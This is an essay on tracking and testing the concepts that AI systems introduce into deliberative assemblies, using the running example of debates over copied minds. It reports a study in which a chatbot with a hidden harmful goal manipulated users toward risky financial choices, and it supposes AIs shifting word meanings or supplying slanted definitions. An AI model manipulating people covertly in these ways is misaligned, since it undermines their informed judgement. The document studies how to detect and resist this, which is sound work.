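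Kitsik borrows an example from the philosopher Emma Bullock, who imagines secretly playing lectures on quantum mechanics to someone asleep. Even if this worked, the vague hope that the sleeper's knowledge might benefit society would not justify it. Anyone who agrees, and who would also refuse to drug the water supply to make people right about tadpoles, already gives authorship some weight. A defender of authorship still has to say how many tadpoles may suffer while people work out the answer for themselves. Kitsik would instead have the AIs explain openly why they compare tadpoles to infants and let people decide. Bentham's Bulldog expects that most people would ignore the explanation. If he is right, the AIs could have saved the tadpoles only by changing people's views without asking them.

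## Recording where a term came from

People can decide whether tadpoles belong with infants only if they notice that somebody has grouped the two together. A provenance record for each important term can help them notice. It lists who introduced the term, when and in what sense, and which conclusions came to rely on it.

Suppose an assembly is deciding what a company may do with copied minds, and its AI has started calling stored scans "dormants". After nine sessions, the record for the word might look like this:

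| Entry | "Dormant" |
|---|---|
| First appearance | Session 4, in a draft agenda |
| Supplier and version | The assembly's AI assistant, version 3.2 |
| Reason | A clerk asked for a shorter name for scans that are not running |
| Sense at the time | A stored scan of someone's mind that no computer is running |
| Terms it replaced | "Stored scan" and "backup" |
| Alternatives offered | None |
| Uptake | Several members used it in session 5, but nobody proposed or voted on it |
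| Later changes of sense | Session 9: the AI's summary also used it for running copies that the company had paused |
| Conclusions that rely on it | Claims 2, 3 and 5 (below), at least in part |

The version number matters because an update could change how the AI uses the word. The older terms give members something to go back to if they drop the new one. The entry for session 9 may matter most. A scan that Ada made at noon has no life of its own to interrupt, but a copy that the company paused on Tuesday may have been halfway through a conversation. Members who were happy to call the scan a dormant never agreed to group the paused copy with it.

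### Taking a word away

With these records, members can check which of their conclusions would still have support if they gave up a term. This check, called a dependency query, requires a list of their claims and the arguments for each, including any terms an argument requires.

Suppose the AI has also been calling copies of the same person "branches", and the assembly has accepted five claims:

| Claim | Support | Without "dormant" | Without "branch" | Without either |
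|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The company can restart any stored scan or paused copy. | Engineers' tests | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| 2. Deleting a stored scan is like killing someone in their sleep. | Claim 1 with "dormant" | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| 3. The company must ask the family before deleting a scan. | Claim 2, or customers' contracts | Supported | Supported | Supported |
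| 4. Switching off one of two running copies kills nobody. | "Branch" (a tree survives losing one) | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| 5. The company may pause one of two running copies without asking it. | Claim 4, or claim 1 with "dormant" (a paused copy is only asleep) | Supported | Supported | Unsupported |

To remove "dormant", members cross out the word and every argument that uses it. Claim 2 then has no argument left, so they cross it out too, along with the argument from claim 2 to claim 3. Claim 3 stays because customers' contracts also require the company to ask the family. Claim 5 still has one of its two arguments.

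Claim 5 also survives the removal of "branch", but its two arguments each rely on a word from the same AI, and the claim has no support once both words are removed. Members may have mistaken the second argument for independent confirmation of the first. They should therefore also run the query by supplier, removing everything that one AI introduced.

Members who cross out claims can miss those that support only each other, because each gives a reason to keep the other. It is safer to start with evidence that uses neither word, such as the engineers' tests and the contracts, and add a claim only when they already have every premise of at least one argument for it.

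An unsupported claim may still be true. Members might find new support for claim 2 by arguing that a restarted scan could live for decades and that deleting the scan prevents this. They would then have to explain why preventing a restart is as bad as killing someone, which they could skip while they were picturing a sleeping person.

The query's results are only as accurate as the list of arguments. A member may have voted for claim 3 because she pictured sleepers being killed, but cited the contracts because they sounded more respectable. The query would not show that her vote depended on the word.

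### Standards and prototypes

Parts of such a system already exist. *PROV-DM* (2013) is a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing where data came from. It covers entities, the activities that produce or use them, and the agents responsible. An entity can be a file, a car or an idea, and the same car may count as one entity in Boston and another in Cambridge. An assembly could likewise treat "dormant" in session 4 and "dormant" in session 9 as two entities, and record the second as a revision of the first.

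The standard doesn't specify how to tell whether one thing influenced another. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painting would not normally count as derived from that paint. Similarly, members could say "dormant" repeatedly without the word affecting their vote. They can use the standard to record that claim 2 depends on the word, but they have to work out for themselves whether it does. *LLMography* (2026), which adapts this approach to conversations with AI, adds that general provenance models don't specify how to represent prompts, corrections or rejected suggestions.

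The closest design to a record for a single term is in *Private Etymology* (Ueno, 2026), which proposes that AI companions track the private expressions they share with a user, such as a raccoon emoji that has come to mean "it couldn't be helped". Each record would include who proposed the expression, which messages show this, how its meaning changed, and whether it is now established, contested or retired. The AI couldn't establish an expression just by repeating it. If nobody knows where an expression came from, the system should mark its origin as unknown, because a language model could easily invent a plausible one.

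Ueno's working prototype does much less. It displays the latest accepted symbol on an Apple Watch, stores no meanings or history, and has not been tested in a user study. Its rule for determining whether a user has accepted a symbol would also suit an assembly badly, because it gives the most weight to repetition. That is reasonable for a private joke, but assembly members may repeat "dormant" only because they need a name for the scans. Their records should keep repetition separate from agreement.

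In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes a system for deliberations with hundreds or thousands of participants. People send in their views, an AI drafts a group statement, and software links each clause to the contributions behind it. Participants can ask what their contribution influenced, or why a clause is there. The software first measures how similar the clause is to each contribution. Since similarity doesn't prove influence, it then runs a test called knockout regeneration, which removes a contribution, has the AI write the clause again and checks how much the clause changes.

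In Zaghouani's hypothetical example, 200 people discuss city transport, and 12 of them want better access for disabled people. The AI's draft mentions "inclusive design". One of those 12 people objects that this phrase leaves out wheelchair-accessible vehicles, which were the core of their argument, and picks a better wording from three alternatives. Tracing where the clause came from helps the group recover a concept that the summary had made vague.

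However, the system traces clauses only to what participants wrote. If the AI came up with "inclusive design" itself, the system might credit whoever had written something similar. Organisers could help address this with a small change to the knockout test, removing every contribution that uses a term and having the AI write the statement again. If the term still appears, the AI probably didn't need participants to supply it.

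Zaghouani presents a framework but reports no results from using it. The estimated computing cost is about $80 for 5,000 participants, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Privacy could be a bigger one, because people may speak less freely about sensitive subjects if others can trace each clause back to them.

### Labelling tactics during a conversation

The best evidence that people can use this kind of information comes from an experiment on manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people in the United States asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

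About half the participants used DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative tactics. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that it could be manipulative. Tags under its replies then showed whether it was using emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how the tactic might affect them and which hidden incentive it might serve.

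Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without labels and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction (d = 0.50). The labels made no clear difference to how confident people were in their beliefs. They worked much better than the general warnings in the autocomplete experiments, perhaps because DISARM picked out particular phrases and gave people a reason to distrust them.

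DISARM also had information that an assembly would not have. The chatbot planned its tactics before writing each reply, and the interface took its labels from that plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text of 100 replies, two of the researchers agreed only moderately. An AI classifier agreed with them barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa between 0.01 and 0.11 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

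Even with accurate labels, people showed no resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. The experiment lasted one session and labelled tactics, such as flattery, rather than concepts. A provenance record could have a much smaller effect. People have an obvious reason to resist when a label exposes a plan to push them into risky investments, but learning that an AI introduced "dormant" in session 4 may only give them a reason to think about the word.

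### Where the trail breaks

Members who fill in the records from memory will probably make mistakes. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then to write a sentence about each idea. Participants did each task sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they tried to remember where each idea and sentence had come from.

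When people got an idea with the chatbot and wrote the sentence themselves, their odds of correctly remembering the idea's source were 95% lower than when they did both alone. For example, if people were right about 95 in 100 of their own ideas (odds of 19 to 1), odds 95% lower would mean they were right about only 49 in 100. They also tended to overestimate how well they had done. Assembly members are in much the same position when an AI suggests a word and they explain it to each other in their own sentences.

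Software can instead record a term's source at the time. *Souffleur* (2026), a display for spoken conversations with AI, shows the person's words in one colour and the AI's in another. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) reports that most mechanisms for people and AI to shape an intention together keep no record of who contributed what. But even a complete log of the assembly's meetings would not show that a member had picked up "dormant" from her own chatbot at home. If she used the word at the next session, believing it was hers, the log would record her as its source.

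An AI can also change the meaning of an existing word. Suppose members use "consent" for what someone has actually agreed to, and the AI's summaries begin to use it for what a copy would probably agree to. Nobody would open a record, because there is no new word. Searching the minutes for "consent" would turn up hundreds of uses, most of which would look normal.

To catch this, members could record how they use important ordinary words before consulting the AI. For example, they could write down whether each of twenty test cases involves consent, then have the AI sort the same cases every few months. A change would show up if the AI began to count a case as consent when nobody had asked the copy. This would protect only the words somebody thought to include, and only against changes that the test cases reveal.

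A paraphrase can keep a concept without using the original word. If a member who dislikes "dormant" writes "people asleep in storage" instead, a search for "dormant" will miss it. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to detect who came up with a text's ideas, regardless of who wrote it. Their detector works from an outline of the text, which removes most of the original wording. To test it, they had 17 computer science students and academics write 50 stories from the outlines of AI-generated ones. Two detectors that judge wording flagged 0% and 8% of these stories as AI-generated, while IdeaLens flagged 68%.

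That is a large improvement, but a story outline contains many ideas, while an assembly may borrow a single distinction. Rajendhran and colleagues say that IdeaLens is weaker on short texts and doesn't handle ideas of mixed origin well. They also warn against treating its estimates as proof that someone used AI.

Terms may often have both human and AI origins. In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) took criticisms from human reviews of scientific papers and had AI models expand them into full reviews. Depending on the model, an AI judge classed 69% to 86% of the resulting sentences as containing both human and AI ideas. Detectors used to identify the source of the ideas in reviews scored about 90% on the original text but about 60% after the researchers removed clues from the wording. A record that allows only one source for each term would often be wrong.

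If the AI never offers a concept and nobody else mentions it, the records will contain no trace of it. For example, the AI might never suggest that a copy could be something like the original's sibling, with a separate life and its own place in the family. Members could then debate branches and dormants for months and keep complete, accurate records, including the names they rejected, without ever recording the sibling idea. Similarly, the investigator who interviewed Carmita Wood could have written down every word she said without recording the term "sexual harassment".

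### Judging the word as well as its source

Accurate records can show where a term came from and which stated arguments depend on it, but not whether the term is a good one. A record for "sexual harassment" would show that a group of women with the same grievance chose the term to advertise a public meeting. Whether it identifies a real wrong depends on what was happening to women at work, though an employer might have used the record to dismiss it as propaganda. An AI could likewise coin a useful term by accident.

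Knowing which AI supplied a term doesn't help much with this, because the AI's past moral concepts are as hard to check as a moral adviser's past advice. Members can still use the source to decide which terms to scrutinize most. Both arguments for claim 5 rely on words from the same AI. That is a good reason to look for another argument, but it doesn't show that pausing a copy without asking would be wrong.

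## Requiring plain-language translation

Members who know that a word came from the AI can try to do without it, and a translation rule would require them to try. Under this rule, no conclusion may rest on an AI-introduced term unless people can restate the conclusion, and the argument for it, without the term. The dependency query excludes every argument that uses "dormant", but the translation rule would let members keep any that they can restate using "a stored scan of someone's mind that no computer is running" instead.

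### Two conditions on a definition

Logicians have worked out when this kind of replacement is safe. The traditional account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), compares a language before and after a definition adds a new term to it. It requires the definition to meet two conditions, eliminability and conservativeness.

Eliminability requires every sentence containing the new term to have an equivalent in the old language, given the definition. Suppose the AI said only that every copy with plans of its own is tavic. Members could then call some copies tavic, but they couldn't translate "this copy of a newborn is not tavic", because the AI didn't say when the word applies to copies without plans.

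Conservativeness requires that a definition not let people prove any sentence of the old language that they couldn't prove without it. Suppose the AI introduces "dormant" with two rules: every stored scan is a dormant, and anyone who deletes a dormant kills a person. Together they imply that anyone who deletes a stored scan kills a person. That sentence doesn't contain "dormant", but members couldn't prove it before. The AI has made a moral claim and presented it as a definition. The insult "boche" similarly lets people infer "he is cruel" from "he is German".

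A definition can also break this condition by accident. Suppose a copy is "senior" if it is older than the other copy. This works for two copies of Ada. With three, the middle copy is senior compared with the youngest but not senior compared with the oldest. Members can then prove a contradiction, which in classical logic implies every statement. The usual fix is to complete the sentence "a copy is senior if and only if ..." using only old words and nothing that changes from one comparison to the next.

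Suppose members use a term that meets both conditions to prove a conclusion, C, from premises in the old language.

1. By eliminability, some sentence in the old language, C*, is equivalent to C given the definition, so members can prove C* too.
2. C* doesn't contain the term, so by conservativeness they can prove it without the definition.
3. Whatever C tells them, they could therefore have concluded from the same premises in old words.

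If a premise contains the term, the members translate the premise first. For example, someone might argue that deleting a dormant kills a person, that Ada's noon scan is a dormant, and that deleting the scan therefore kills a person. Translated, the first premise becomes "deleting a stored scan that no computer is running kills a person". The verdict depends on that premise, which the members disagree about and can now examine directly.

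The proof concerns what people could conclude, which may be much more than they would ever have thought of. It also depends on the starting language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a definition can meet both conditions when added to one language and fail when added to another. If members already talk about "branches", the AI could define a dormant as "a branch that is not running", and the definition would pass. The assembly therefore needs to specify its starting language, perhaps as the words members used before the AI joined. The provenance records would show which words to exclude.

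### Why a clear definition is not enough

People can respond differently to a term and its definition even when the two mean the same thing. In *The explanatory effect of a label*, Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) asked 160 American adults to read short stories about odd behaviour. In one, Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokes that he should. Some participants read that he had a tendency to imitate people and obey commands. Others read that he had "Depathapy", followed by the same description. The researchers had invented the word, and it meant nothing beyond that description.

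On a scale from 1 to 7, people found the explanation more satisfying with the name (4.40) than without it (3.40). They also blamed the person less when the tendency was named (4.55 against 5.40). In a second experiment, where both versions called the tendency a "condition", the name still made the explanation more satisfying, but the difference in blame was small and not statistically significant.

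Giffin and colleagues think a name leads people to assume that an underlying cause produces the behaviour. In a third experiment, both versions said that the condition caused the behaviour, and the gap in satisfaction shrank to about a third of a point. The definition in the first experiment was conservative, but if this explanation is right, readers added a premise of their own and drew conclusions from the name that the definition didn't support.

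Banning a word after people have seen it may not undo its effects. Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov (2022), in *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, replicated the effects on satisfaction and blame with 314 people in Russia. They then had 133 students read one of the stories and, a week later, write down what they remembered. Only 5 of the 68 who had seen "depathapy" mentioned the word, but 72% of that group described the behaviour as an illness, compared with 25% of the other students.

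The students who had seen the word also assigned less blame. This result is harder to interpret, because the questionnaire matched the version they had read and probably reminded them of the word. Their recollections are better evidence that they kept the idea after forgetting the word, because they wrote them before answering the questionnaire. An assembly that spent a month talking about dormants might likewise forget the word and still think of the scans as sleeping people.

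A word may also become more persuasive as more people use it. *Explaining without Information*, by Hemmatian and Sloman, reports that people rate explanations as more natural and more comprehensive when the label in them is in common use, even if the label only names the thing it is supposed to explain. "It's a dormant" might therefore sound like a poor reason in session 4 and a good one in session 40, even though nobody has learned anything about scans in between. To reduce these effects, members could read the plain version of an argument and record a judgement before they hear the new term.

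### Arguing with the word banned

The easiest test is to ban the word for a session and ask someone who accepts the argument to restate it. The ban should also cover words that evoke the same image, such as "asleep" and "wake", or the speaker will substitute one of them.

The assembly claimed that switching off one of two running copies kills nobody, because a tree survives losing a branch. Asked to restate this without "branch" or the tree, a supporter might say that Ada survives as long as one copy of her is running. Members can then ask whether that is true of the copy that is switched off. If they decide it is, the claim stands and they know why. If the supporter can't find anything to replace the tree, members were treating the word "branch" as a reason.

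Much of the difficulty of legal language seems to come from how it is written rather than from its specialized concepts. This is relevant when experts object that plain words lose distinctions that their own terms preserve. In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) compared contracts with ordinary English, using about 3.5 million words of contracts according to MIT News. They then tested 108 people on passages written in different ways, and found that interrupting one clause with another reduced recall more than the other features they tested. MIT reports that lawyers in a later study preferred contracts in plain English and rated them as enforceable as the usual kind.

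The lawyers gave opinions, and a court might disagree with them. Contracts also mostly concern things people already understand, such as rent and debts, so a lease is easier to put into plain language than "tavic". But the results mean that an assembly shouldn't assume a hard sentence contains a deep concept. It should simplify the grammar first and then see which words are still hard to understand.

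Members may also make their own texts harder to understand. In experiments with 286 people, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson found that participants asked to write official laws used more convoluted language. This fits their "magic spell hypothesis", roughly that people use strange wording to signal a text's special authority. An assembly drafting a charter for copied minds might therefore bring back technical terms at the last moment, so it should run the test on the final text as well as on the discussion.

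### Having someone else rebuild the concept

A member who has used "tavic" for weeks may find a translation clear only because she already knows what it is meant to say. A better judge is someone who has never heard the term. They read the translation, explain the idea in their own words, and give a few examples of what it does and doesn't cover. If they get it wrong, the members rewrite the translation and try again with somebody new.

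This follows the International Plain Language Federation's outcome-based standard, which is whether the intended readers can find what they need, understand it and use it. *Clear, easy, plain, and simple as keywords for text simplification* explains that some other definitions of plain language rely on readability formulas and others on rules about wording. A formula that counts syllables would rate a short sentence containing "tavic" as easy to read, even if readers didn't know what the word meant.

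Medicine has tried something similar on a large scale with teach-back, in which a patient explains in their own words what a nurse or doctor has just told them. The clinician corrects any misunderstanding and checks again. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) points out that the purpose is to test how clear the explanation was. An assembly should likewise blame the translation when a reader misunderstands it.

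Asking people whether they understand is a poor test of whether they do. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of the patients could state it correctly. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study in Romania, found that how well people thought they understood a consent form differed from how well they did when tested.

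Teach-back gave positive results in 19 of the 20 studies that Talevski and colleagues reviewed, although they rated only four as strong. In one emergency department, patients who had explained their instructions back later recalled 82.1% of them, compared with 70.0% for other patients. In a study of inhalers, 86% of 42 patients used the device correctly after one round of teach-back, and all did after a second. The benefit doesn't always last. Among people with diabetes, teach-back improved immediate recall, but two weeks later those patients remembered no more than patients who had only the lesson.

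More recent reviews offer weaker support for teach-back. Şenol and colleagues found nine randomised trials with parents and other carers, most of which combined teach-back with pictures, dosing tools or simpler leaflets. In the trial that came closest to isolating teach-back, carers were taught how much toothpaste to give a child, with or without teach-back, and the groups did not differ significantly. The review also cites a new meta-analysis of adult patients and their carers that found no consistent effect on knowledge. Teach-back is therefore better supported as a way to find misunderstandings than as a way to correct them, and the assembly needs it only to find them.

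Someone also has to check that the test takes place. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes a study in which medical residents believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but used it 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time. Members who are sure they always check their translations may be just as wrong, so the provenance record for each term should include who tried to rebuild it and what they got wrong.

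A reader could still pass by reciting the translation. A patient who repeats "two tablets with food" probably knows enough to take the tablets. But a person who repeats the definition of "tavic" may not know what to do with a copy unlike any in the definition.

### Sorting new cases without the AI

The most demanding test therefore uses cases that nobody has discussed. Suppose the translation says that a copy is tavic if it has made a plan that no other copy shares. Members write descriptions of 100 copies, including awkward ones, such as a copy that made a plan and forgot it. The AI sorts them and the results stay sealed. A person who has read only the translation then sorts the same copies without AI help. The results might look like this:

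| | Person answers "tavic" | Person answers "not tavic" |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers "tavic" | 70 | 10 |
| AI answers "not tavic" | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 copies, which sounds good. But each of them called 80 copies tavic, so they would often have agreed by luck. If both had handed out their answers at random in those proportions, they would both have answered "tavic" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the copies and "not tavic" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68% in all. Cohen's kappa, the statistic that Smith and colleagues used for their manipulation labels, corrects for this:

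κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The person's kappa is only 0.375, or three eighths of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. If both had called half the copies tavic, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. The estimate is also rough. With 100 cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.62, and members would need about 400 cases to halve that width.

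Members should also look at where the disagreements fall. Under the committee's rule, the company may switch off a copy that isn't tavic. The AI put 20 copies in that group, and the person agreed about only 10 of them. An average over all 100 cases hides this disagreement over half of the copies that the AI's classification would allow the company to switch off.

Two comparisons would help explain a low or high score. The first is with people who sort the copies by common sense, without reading the translation. If they also reach 0.375, readers learned nothing from the translation. The second is between two people who have read it. If they agree closely with each other but poorly with the AI, they have learned a clear concept that differs from the AI's, and the assembly can debate that concept on its merits. If they also disagree with each other, the translation is too vague and needs another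 draft.

The kappa required depends on the purpose. The assembly should choose its threshold before it sees the AI's answers, and set it higher for deleting copies than for deciding which ones to interview.

### What the rule would shut out

Some useful concepts are hard to define briefly. People learn many words from examples, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defining a word by pointing can add a term that no existing words could replace. For example, someone can point to an insect on a branch and name it "Charlie" even if the language had no other way to pick out that insect. A strict translation rule would exclude such terms, along with any machine concepts too complicated for people to define in simpler terms. The assembly could relax the rule by accepting a set of examples as a translation if people who study them can reliably sort new cases.

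Limiting the length of a translation would help ensure that members have time to read it, but a clear translation can take a lot of words. *Beyond Readability* describes a rewrite of a doctor's visit notes that made the connections between statements clear and lengthened the notes from 326 words to 1,219. Readers remembered more of this version than of the original notes or a version with dictionary definitions, and a 300-word limit would have ruled it out. Extra length doesn't guarantee clarity, though. The same treatment did less for a document about a clinical trial, where it raised median recall only from 9 statements to 10.5 and didn't reduce errors.

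A length limit also favours familiar ideas, which can be stated briefly because people already have words for them. "A stored scan is a backup" takes six words. The idea that a copy is something like the original's sibling might need two pages to explain when its separate life began, what it inherits and what it owes the original's mother. Under a 50-word limit, members would hear the full case for the backup view but only part of the case for the sibling view. *From complexity to clarity* reviews research showing that people tend to prefer simply written text and pay more attention to it, so the backup view would have an advantage even without a limit. Giving every side the same reading time, and giving them all more when an idea is new, would reduce this bias but slow the assembly down.

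Another difficulty is that the AI may write the translation. Suppose it translates "dormant" as "a person whose mind is waiting to be restarted". This definition uses only existing words and meets both of the logicians' conditions. To call Ada's scan a dormant in this sense, members would first have to show that it is a person and that it is waiting for something. They would probably skip that step, because they have called the scans dormants for weeks. Translating the word as "a file that could be used to run a copy of someone's mind" suggests instead that the scan is not a person.

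Neither version needs to contain a lie. Asking the model what it means by the word may not help, since Gemma's explanations of its new words could work on a model and still mislead a person. Members can protect themselves by having two people write the translation together, one who wants to keep the scans and one who wants to delete them, using only wording that both accept. They might settle on "a stored scan that no computer is running", which leaves the argument about persons for later. This works only if the two writers disagree about the assumption that could slant the translation. If both already think of the scans as asleep, they could agree on a slanted translation without noticing.

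### When a term fails

If nobody can translate a term well enough, the assembly can ban it. A ban is easy to understand and stops any conclusion from openly relying on the word, but members may lose something true. The women in Carmita Wood's group could describe what had happened to them long before anyone could have written a definition that reliably sorted new cases, and a ban at that stage might have ended the discussion. A ban would also encourage people to reintroduce the idea under another name.

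Quarantine is milder because it lets members use the term to ask questions and find cases worth examining, but they may not base a decision on it until somebody produces a translation that passes. With "tavic", for example, they could ask why the AI had treated two similar copies differently and then look for the difference themselves. This lets members keep exploring a promising concept, but it delays decisions, and a quarantined word can still affect what people notice. Someone would have to make sure that members who use "tavic" to choose which copies to discuss don't also use it to decide what happens to those copies.

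The assembly could also use the term but give the AI's reports only partial weight, and state how much. Suppose members think there is a 50% chance that switching off copy 7 would kill someone. The AI reports that copy 7 isn't tavic. If members trusted this report completely, they would lower their estimate to 4%. If they give it half weight, they lower their estimate to 27%, halfway between 50% and 4%. This lets them learn from the AI without pretending to understand the term, and it shows how much risk remains. Few people would switch off a copy to save electricity if they thought there was a 27% chance of killing someone.

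But the half weight is a guess, because members who can't check the term have little basis for choosing a half over a tenth. The calculation makes their guess look more exact than it is. They may also count the same evidence several times if three arguments rely on "tavic" and each seems to offer independent support. And people don't always manage to discount what they have been told to distrust. In the financial aid experiments, participants knew that the income brackets were arbitrary and still followed them.

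A discount makes most sense when members can soon check the term against results. Suppose the AI warns that some paused copies are "frayed" and have begun to lose memories, but nobody can translate the word. Members could restart ten copies that the AI calls frayed and ten that it doesn't, and ask them all about their lives. If nine of the first ten had memory gaps and only one of the others did, the assembly would have a reason to give the next warning more weight. Members can't check "tavic" this way, so quarantine is safer.

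## Comparing conclusions under rival concept suppliers

A term can pass every translation test and still lead people to a conclusion they would not have reached with a different term. Everyone in the assembly may know exactly what "dormant" means without knowing what they would have decided after three months of calling the scans "backups". Organisers can check for this with the rival-supplier test, in which they give similar groups different concepts and compare their conclusions.

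### How the test would run

Take the assembly that has 100 units of legal protection to divide among humans, animals and digital minds. One AI drafts a form that lists digital minds as a single category, and a rival AI's form lists three kinds. The organisers could test how much this matters as follows:

1. They write a factual briefing and a final question before choosing any suppliers. The question might be "How many of the 100 units should all digital minds get together?" Every group receives the same briefing and question.
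2. They recruit people, ask each of them the final question once, and then assign people to groups and groups to suppliers at random.
3. Each group discusses the problem for the same length of time, using its own supplier's terms and categories. Some groups use only concepts that people made without AI help, such as a glossary written by a panel of lawyers.
4. Each member privately writes down an answer and the reasons for it.
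5. Groups with different suppliers then meet, exchange concepts and answer again.

Suppliers are assigned at random because people who already cared about digital minds might otherwise choose the longer form, and the organisers couldn't tell whether the form had any effect. Members have to answer before the groups meet because afterwards everyone has heard everyone else's concepts. The groups with human-made concepts are included in case both AIs push people the same way, which would otherwise look like agreement.

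It is hard to give every group the same facts. If the briefing says that a company holds 4,000 digital minds, the organisers have already chosen a way to count them. They could instead describe the computers, files and running programs, and let each group decide how many minds there are.

If every group ends up near 27 units, the conclusion probably doesn't depend on anything that differs between the suppliers. The agreement means more if the groups also give similar reasons. If one group wants 27 units because digital minds might suffer, and another because companies might exploit them, they will disagree once someone shows that digital minds can't suffer.

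If some groups end up at 27 units and others at 40, the conclusion depends on the supplier, but neither set of concepts is necessarily bad. The longer form may have reminded people of minds they had overlooked, or the question may have several defensible answers. The written reasons can help explain the difference. Someone who gave 40 units might write that characters in simulations have no way to ask for help, and the other groups can consider that reason. If nobody can explain the extra units, the layout of the form is a more likely cause.

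The assembly can act on part of a divided result without settling the disagreement. It could give humans, animals and digital minds the lower of the two figures that the forms produced for each (35, 25 and 26.7 units) and hold back the other 13.3 units until it knows more. Some questions don't allow a partial decision like this. The company must either delete Ada's scan or keep it, though if it keeps the scan, it can still delete it later.

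### How many people it takes

Suppose the averages really are 26.7 and 40, and that individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 units. The size of the effect is then

d = (40 − 26.7) / 20 ≈ 0.67

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. If everyone answers independently, each supplier needs roughly

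n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 36 people

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

But people who have spent a weekend arguing with each other don't answer independently. One eloquent member may move a whole group. The intra-group correlation measures this as the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. At 0, members of a group are no more alike than strangers, and at 1 every group is unanimous. With groups of 12 and a correlation of 0.2, the organisers have to multiply the number of people by

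1 + (12 − 1) × 0.2 = 3.2

That makes about 115 people for each supplier, or 10 groups of 12. Groups of six would need a multiplier of 2, so 72 people in 12 groups would be enough, although each group would hear fewer points of view. The correlation of 0.2 is a guess. If it were 0.4, the organisers would need 17 groups of 12 for each supplier, so they should estimate it in a pilot first.

With 10 groups per supplier, the 95% margin of error on the gap between two suppliers is about 9 units either way. If both sets of groups averaged 27, the organisers could rule out a gap much larger than 9 units, but they could not conclude that the suppliers made no difference, because a smaller gap could go undetected.

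A concept can also split the group without changing the average, for example by moving half the members' answers up by 10 units and the other half down by 10. The organisers should therefore compare how spread out the answers are, and use the answers members gave before the discussion to see who moved.

### Differences between human suppliers as a yardstick

Any two concept suppliers will lead an assembly to somewhat different conclusions, so the assembly needs to know how large a difference should worry it. A sensible benchmark is the difference between human suppliers. An assembly that took its concepts from lawyers would probably reach a somewhat different conclusion from one that took them from biologists, and most people accept that kind of difference as normal in public life.

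The results might look like this:

| Supplier | Average for digital minds |
|---|---|
| AI with one category | 26.7 |
| AI with three categories | 40 |
| Panel of lawyers | 25 |
| Panel of biologists | 30 |

The two AIs are 13.3 units apart, while the two human panels are only 5 apart. The AI with one category falls between the panels, and the other AI falls well outside them. That would be a good reason to look closely at the longer form before relying on it, but not a reason to reject it. Disagreement with a deliberative poll in 1970 would not have discredited the concept of "sexual harassment" either.

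This comparison takes many more people because each of the two gaps has its own margin of error. With 10 groups per supplier, the organisers couldn't tell 13.3 from 5 with any confidence. For an 80% chance of doing so, they would need about 49 groups for each of the four suppliers, or nearly 2,400 people. A national government could afford that for a few important questions, but a hospital committee couldn't and would have to treat the yardstick as a rough guide.

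The result also depends on which human suppliers are chosen. Two panels from the same law school might differ by only one unit, making almost any AI look strange, while a monastery and an animal rights group might differ by 40, making almost any AI look normal. Organisers could reduce this problem by using several human suppliers, choosing them before anyone sees a result, and publishing every gap. Adding more people to the lawyers' groups wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise figure for the same panel.

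### When rival concepts meet

A seemingly simpler approach is to give everyone both sets of concepts and let them judge for themselves. Political scientists have studied a similar situation, because voters usually hear an issue described in more than one way.

Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault pointed out in 2004 that most framing experiments had shown each person only one side. In one of their own experiments, people considered whether to let a hate group hold a rally. Those who heard only about free speech, or only about public safety, tended to follow what they had heard. Those who heard both tended to choose the side that fitted values they already held. In the same year, James Druckman tested problems like Tversky and Kahneman's, in which a disease threatens 600 people. Some participants read one description of the problem and then the opposite one. Others discussed the problem with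 people who had read the opposite description. Both methods weakened the framing effect and often removed it.

These results are encouraging for questions on which people already have values to rely on. But a person may never have had a view about stored scans, so it is less clear what she relies on when the terms "dormant" and "backup" offset each other's influence.

Opposing frames also don't always cancel. In experiments published in 2007, Druckman and Dennis Chong had people rate how persuasive various frames were, and then combined the frames. One issue was a proposal to limit a city's growth. Protecting open space was a strong frame for the proposal and economic cost was a strong frame against it, and together they roughly balanced. When people saw a strong frame and a weak one, the strong one usually had more influence on their opinions, even if they saw the weak one more often. A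 frame counted as strong if people found it persuasive, whether or not it was right. The image of a sleeping person may persuade people more than the image of a spare file simply because it is more vivid.

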